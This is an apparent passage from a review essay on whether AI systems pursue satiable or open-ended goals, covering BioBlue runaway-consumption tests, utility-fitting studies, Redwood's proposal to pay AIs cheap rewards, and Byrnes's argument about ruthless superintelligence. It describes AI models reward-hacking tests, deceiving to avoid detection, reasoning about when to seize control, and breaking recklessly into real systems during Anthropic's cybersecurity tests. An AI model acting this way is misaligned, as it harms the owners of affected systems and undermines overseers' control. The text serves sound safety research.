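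A person who is born clever develops abilities and attachments together over about twenty years. Enhancing someone at 40 would suddenly change the balance of their brain, and they might have more in common with the patients in DOMINION than with a mathematical prodigy. The effect would presumably depend on the method. A method that speeds up learning might not affect motives, while anything that acts on dopamine could change them directly, as methylphenidate may already do slightly.

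Trials of smart drugs have mostly measured attention and memory. Researchers could start to investigate whether enhancement changes people's values, though their current methods are weak. Before a trial of a drug or implant, they could ask volunteers what they care about and which changes they would accept, then ask the volunteers again afterwards, along with their families.

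## Tests of AI systems for satiable and open-ended goals

Researchers can run the same AI system many times and change one thing at a time, but nobody can yet compare a person's values before and after a large gain in intelligence. Most of the relevant tests use large language models, which first learn to predict text and then learn to follow instructions.

### Tasks with a stopping point

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether such models stop when they have enough. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. At each step, a model read a few numbers describing its situation, replied with an amount to consume or harvest, and then read how much reward it had earned. Each model did each task ten times, for 100 steps at a time. There were four tasks:

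- One set point: keep a bodily level near its target while random changes push it up or down.
- Two set points: do the same for two independent levels.
- Diminishing returns: divide ten units per step between two goods, each of which brings less reward the more of it the model already has.
- Sustainability: harvest potatoes steadily while leaving enough to regrow.

With one set point, both models kept the level close to its target and consumed nothing when it was too high. Food was unlimited and asking for more took no extra effort, so neither scarcity nor effort explains why they stopped.

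Maintaining two set points was much harder. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one of them until it was more than 220 above its target of 100. In another run, it asked for 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing its requests, with brief interruptions, until it was asking for 325 at a time. The level ended nearly 11,000 above its target, although the rewards penalised any large excess.

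In one run with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its units fairly evenly between the two goods, but from the eleventh step it put all ten units per step into the same one. It finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. If a unit's value is inversely proportional to the amount already held, one more unit of the other good would have been worth about seven times as much as one more of the good it chose. Telling the models that balancing the two goods was beneficial helped, but some runs still failed.

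In the potato task, Claude harvested too many potatoes but never used them all up. GPT-4o mini did the opposite of taking as much as possible. It let the stock grow to its limit and then harvested too few, often repeating the sequence two, three, four.

It is unclear how often the models failed. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that some runs succeeded to the end, and that models usually did not recover once they started to fail. They prefer individual runs to averages because averages hide when each failure began and which quantity the model was increasing. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but a count of failures would also have helped. Even with a count, the estimated failure rate would be imprecise, since five failures in ten runs would be compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

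### Whether the models were maximising

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser and suggest several possible causes. Reinforcement learning usually treats more reward as better without limit, so a model trained this way might fall back on increasing a number when it is uncertain. Training might also teach models to add up separate rewards using fixed weights. If a unit of one good is always worth 1 and a unit of the other is always worth 0.9, the best plan is to take only the first. Long, repetitive tasks might also gradually change a model's internal activity.

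A simpler possibility is that the models were continuing a pattern in their own recent answers. Language models learn to do this with text, and after 15, 20, 25 the obvious next number is 30. The revised abstract of *BioBlue* favours this kind of explanation.

The details of the runs support copying as the explanation. A model maximising one quantity could have requested a million units at once, but GPT-4o mini added five at a time. In the run that ended more than 220 above target, its requests over eight of the last ten steps were 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. Copying explains this countdown more easily than a goal of getting more does. The model's behaviour resembles that of the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

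However, copying does not explain why the trouble appeared with two set points and not with one. Researchers could test this explanation by stopping a run after it has gone wrong and giving the same numbers, without the earlier answers, to a fresh copy of the model. The current levels would be enough for it to choose the right amount. If the fresh copy waited for the level to fall, the earlier answers were probably the cause.

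The successes show that a language model can carry out a satiable goal that someone gives it. But every goal in these tasks came from the instructions, so even the successes are little evidence about any goals the models have of their own. No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests with the much more capable models of late 2026.

### Fitting utility functions to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that nobody had put in the instructions by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

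The answers varied, so the researchers gave each outcome a range of utilities, with average μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a coin flip decided every choice, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the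 time.

Consistent choices don't show that a model has an open-ended goal. A person who wants ten loaves and has no use for an eleventh also chooses consistently. Ranking outcomes doesn't show that a model is trying to bring them about either, since a critic can rank 500 films without wanting to make one.

In some more relevant results, the outcomes involved different amounts of something, such as lives saved, and a logarithm often fitted the utilities well. A logarithm has no ceiling, but a curve that levels off beyond the tested amounts would fit the same answers. Even a system with logarithmic utilities could stop early, as in the example of food and books.

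Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes by how much they would help an AI spread copies of itself, giving more weight to copies that resembled it, which is close to measuring inclusive fitness. These scores correlated moderately with the models' utilities, above 0.5 for some models. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that the scores account for about a quarter of the variation in a model's utilities, so these models were not simply fitness maximisers. Larger models were also less willing to accept a future in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as the argument from Gandhi's pill would predict, but the evidence for this comes only from their answers to questions.

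### Whether the preferences survive rewording

A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices and still fail when the options change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They used another model to write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, then compared all seven with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should prefer a better version to that alternative at least as often.

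The table gives the share of comparisons in which improving the outcome never made a model less likely to choose it.

| Model | Without time to reason | With time to reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one. This is evidence against a simple rule that preferences become more coherent as models grow. However, the test is strict. A drop from 50% to 48% at any of the six steps counts as a failure, so a model could fail often while still mostly favouring better outcomes.

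The study was not designed to detect satiation. It excluded recreation because the value of recreation diminishes with time. It also excluded many outcomes that could be improved only by increasing a quantity, which would be the most useful for testing whether a model's preferences can be satiated. A satiable preference would also pass the test, because the test allows the share of choices to stay level as an outcome improves.

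Other work also suggests that a single ranking is too simple to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a model's answers as a mixture of several hidden rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge what a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, they should be willing to pay £10 to exchange the second for the first. No single utility function could reproduce the models' answers. But the models were guessing somebody else's preferences, so their answers are only indirect evidence about their own.

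### Whether models work for what they prefer

Hungry animals work for food, and a want that never affects effort would be an unlikely open-ended goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect effort in seven language models. They first fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and the rankings predicted new choices with about 94% accuracy. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

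Judges who could not see the promised outcomes chose the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A direct appeal to try hard produced the preferred work in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better. Promising a plainly harmful outcome made the work worse than promising no outcome.

If the models had simply not believed in the sponsor, the harmful outcomes should have made no difference either. Training may have taught the models to avoid helping obvious harm without giving them a general drive to bring about whatever they rank highly. The experiment measured only the quality of short pieces of writing, so preferences might still affect other decisions, such as which task to take on. Still, the result makes a consistent ranking weaker evidence that a model has a goal it would pursue regardless of the consequences.

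### Satisfying an AI's cheap wants

If AI systems develop unintended wants, some of those wants may be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends giving a system what it wants when this takes few resources and developers have not caught the system undermining their control. The main example is an AI that wants a high score for its work. Developers could give it a high score without letting that score change the version that people use.

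The proposal compares such wants to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. But a well-fed person can be good company, and stable societies usually let people get food honestly. In the same way, an AI that already had its score might stop looking for ways to cheat and concentrate on being helpful.

To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, adjusting the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. If getting what it wants is worth 1 to the AI and getting caught is worth 0, the payment is worth 0.99. If the AI is 90% sure that developers will keep their promise, cooperating is worth 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, so it would try to seize control only if it thought it had more than an 89% chance of success. An AI that expected only 0.3 from cooperating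 would try if it thought its chance was above 30%.

This reasoning depends on the AI having no larger ambitions. If it also has one insatiable want, satisfying the others may leave it free to concentrate on that one. A want can also be easy to satisfy each time it arises and still be open-ended. An AI that wants the top score on its current task can be given it, but one that wants as many top scores as possible, for as long as possible, would always have a reason to want more computers and more time.

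Redwood Research describes several other limits:

- The AI may hide its wants, or may not believe that developers will pay.
- It may become lazy once it is satisfied. Training it to work hard again could teach it to be dissatisfied with the payment.
- It may overestimate its chance of taking control and try too early.
- A vastly more powerful AI might be so sure of success that no cheap payment would be enough.

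A small trial showed how hard it is to find out what an AI wants. In two conversations, the proposal's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a charity donation and a 90% chance of some other cheap reward. The model denied having hidden wants of this kind, though it chose the donation in one conversation. An AI without such wants would deny having them, but so would an AI that had them and expected developers to disapprove.

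The results of Zhou and Ackerman are also relevant because giving a model an outcome it ranks highly will not make it safer if that outcome does not affect its behaviour. The proposal seems most useful for wants that already cause trouble, such as a desire for high scores that leads an AI to cheat on tests.

### Restraint that comes from social drives

A hungry person who could safely steal often chooses not to because they would feel guilty or do not want to hurt the owner. In the February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that advanced AI will lack this restraint unless someone works out how to build it in.

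Byrnes argues that nobody founds a successful company or a new science by acting at random, so an AI that could do such things must either have learned to imitate people who do them or have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. Such a search uses any means that work. An AI that searches for ways to make someone happy may find that drugging them is the most reliable, and one taught that lying is bad may learn only to avoid getting caught. People search for ways to fulfil their desires too, but evolution also gave them social instincts.

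Byrnes thinks present language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, and so imitate human restraint as well. He therefore does not claim that they are ruthless. In his view, imitation cannot support centuries of new discoveries without human help, so a superintelligence would have to rely on searching for whatever works.

One reader objected that people make new discoveries while keeping their social instincts, so a system that imitated people well enough might do the same. Developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning, and human-like goals from earlier training might survive it. Byrnes replied that over a long period of independent discovery, whatever process selected useful new ideas would gradually dilute the influence of the human examples. Either outcome seems possible. If models start to make discoveries far beyond their training data, researchers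 can check whether they also become more willing to deceive people.

The essay is about how an agent pursues its goals, not whether those goals have an end. A ruthless agent might steal a concert ticket and want nothing more, and a kind agent might never stop trying to cure diseases. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an animal stops eating because more food would be bad for it, not out of concern for others. A developer could build a similar limit into an AI's reward. This would give the AI a reason to stop, but it might still lie to reach its set point.

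### Persistence without an unlimited aim

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models that broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This is a serious failure of restraint, but it does not show that the models had open-ended goals, because an agent can pursue a limited goal recklessly and still stop once it is achieved.

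What a system does after it succeeds is more informative than how hard it tries beforehand:

| What drives the system | What it does once the task is complete | What it does with extra resources |
|---|---|---|
| A limited task | Stops | Leaves them unused |
| An unlimited aim | Looks for more to do | Uses them |
| A copied pattern | Repeats its recent actions | May ignore them |

Some systems continue when they should stop. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which an agent pursues a temporary step instead of the task that step was meant to serve. In one example, an agent's first search finds the actress it needs to answer a question, but the agent continues with unproductive steps. In another, an agent whose job is to check answers keeps rejecting them, and the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure. This behaviour wastes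 resources and harms the overall task, so a system that was maximising the task's success would avoid it.

### What current systems can tell us about more capable ones

Tests of existing models can show some of what is possible. BioBlue shows that a trained system can respect a limit but can also stop respecting it, even when it has all the information it needs. The experiments on writing show that a system can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. These findings rule out the claim that training always produces a maximiser.

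Predicting what a far more capable system would do from these tests is much harder. Models may copy their recent answers less often as they improve, and the runaway numbers in BioBlue would then disappear without anyone having solved a problem with the models' values. Better reasoning might also make a model's preferences more consistent and its actions more likely to follow them, which could make good values more reliable or bad values more dangerous.

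A model may also stop today only because continuing would take too many resources, like the agent that bought nine books. Tests could allow for this by offering a model ways to continue that take fewer and fewer resources after it has finished a task, along with other things it could do instead. If it still stopped each time, that would be better evidence of a satiable goal than a single refusal. Researchers would still have to repeat the test on each new model, and no safe test can offer a model real control over the world's resources.
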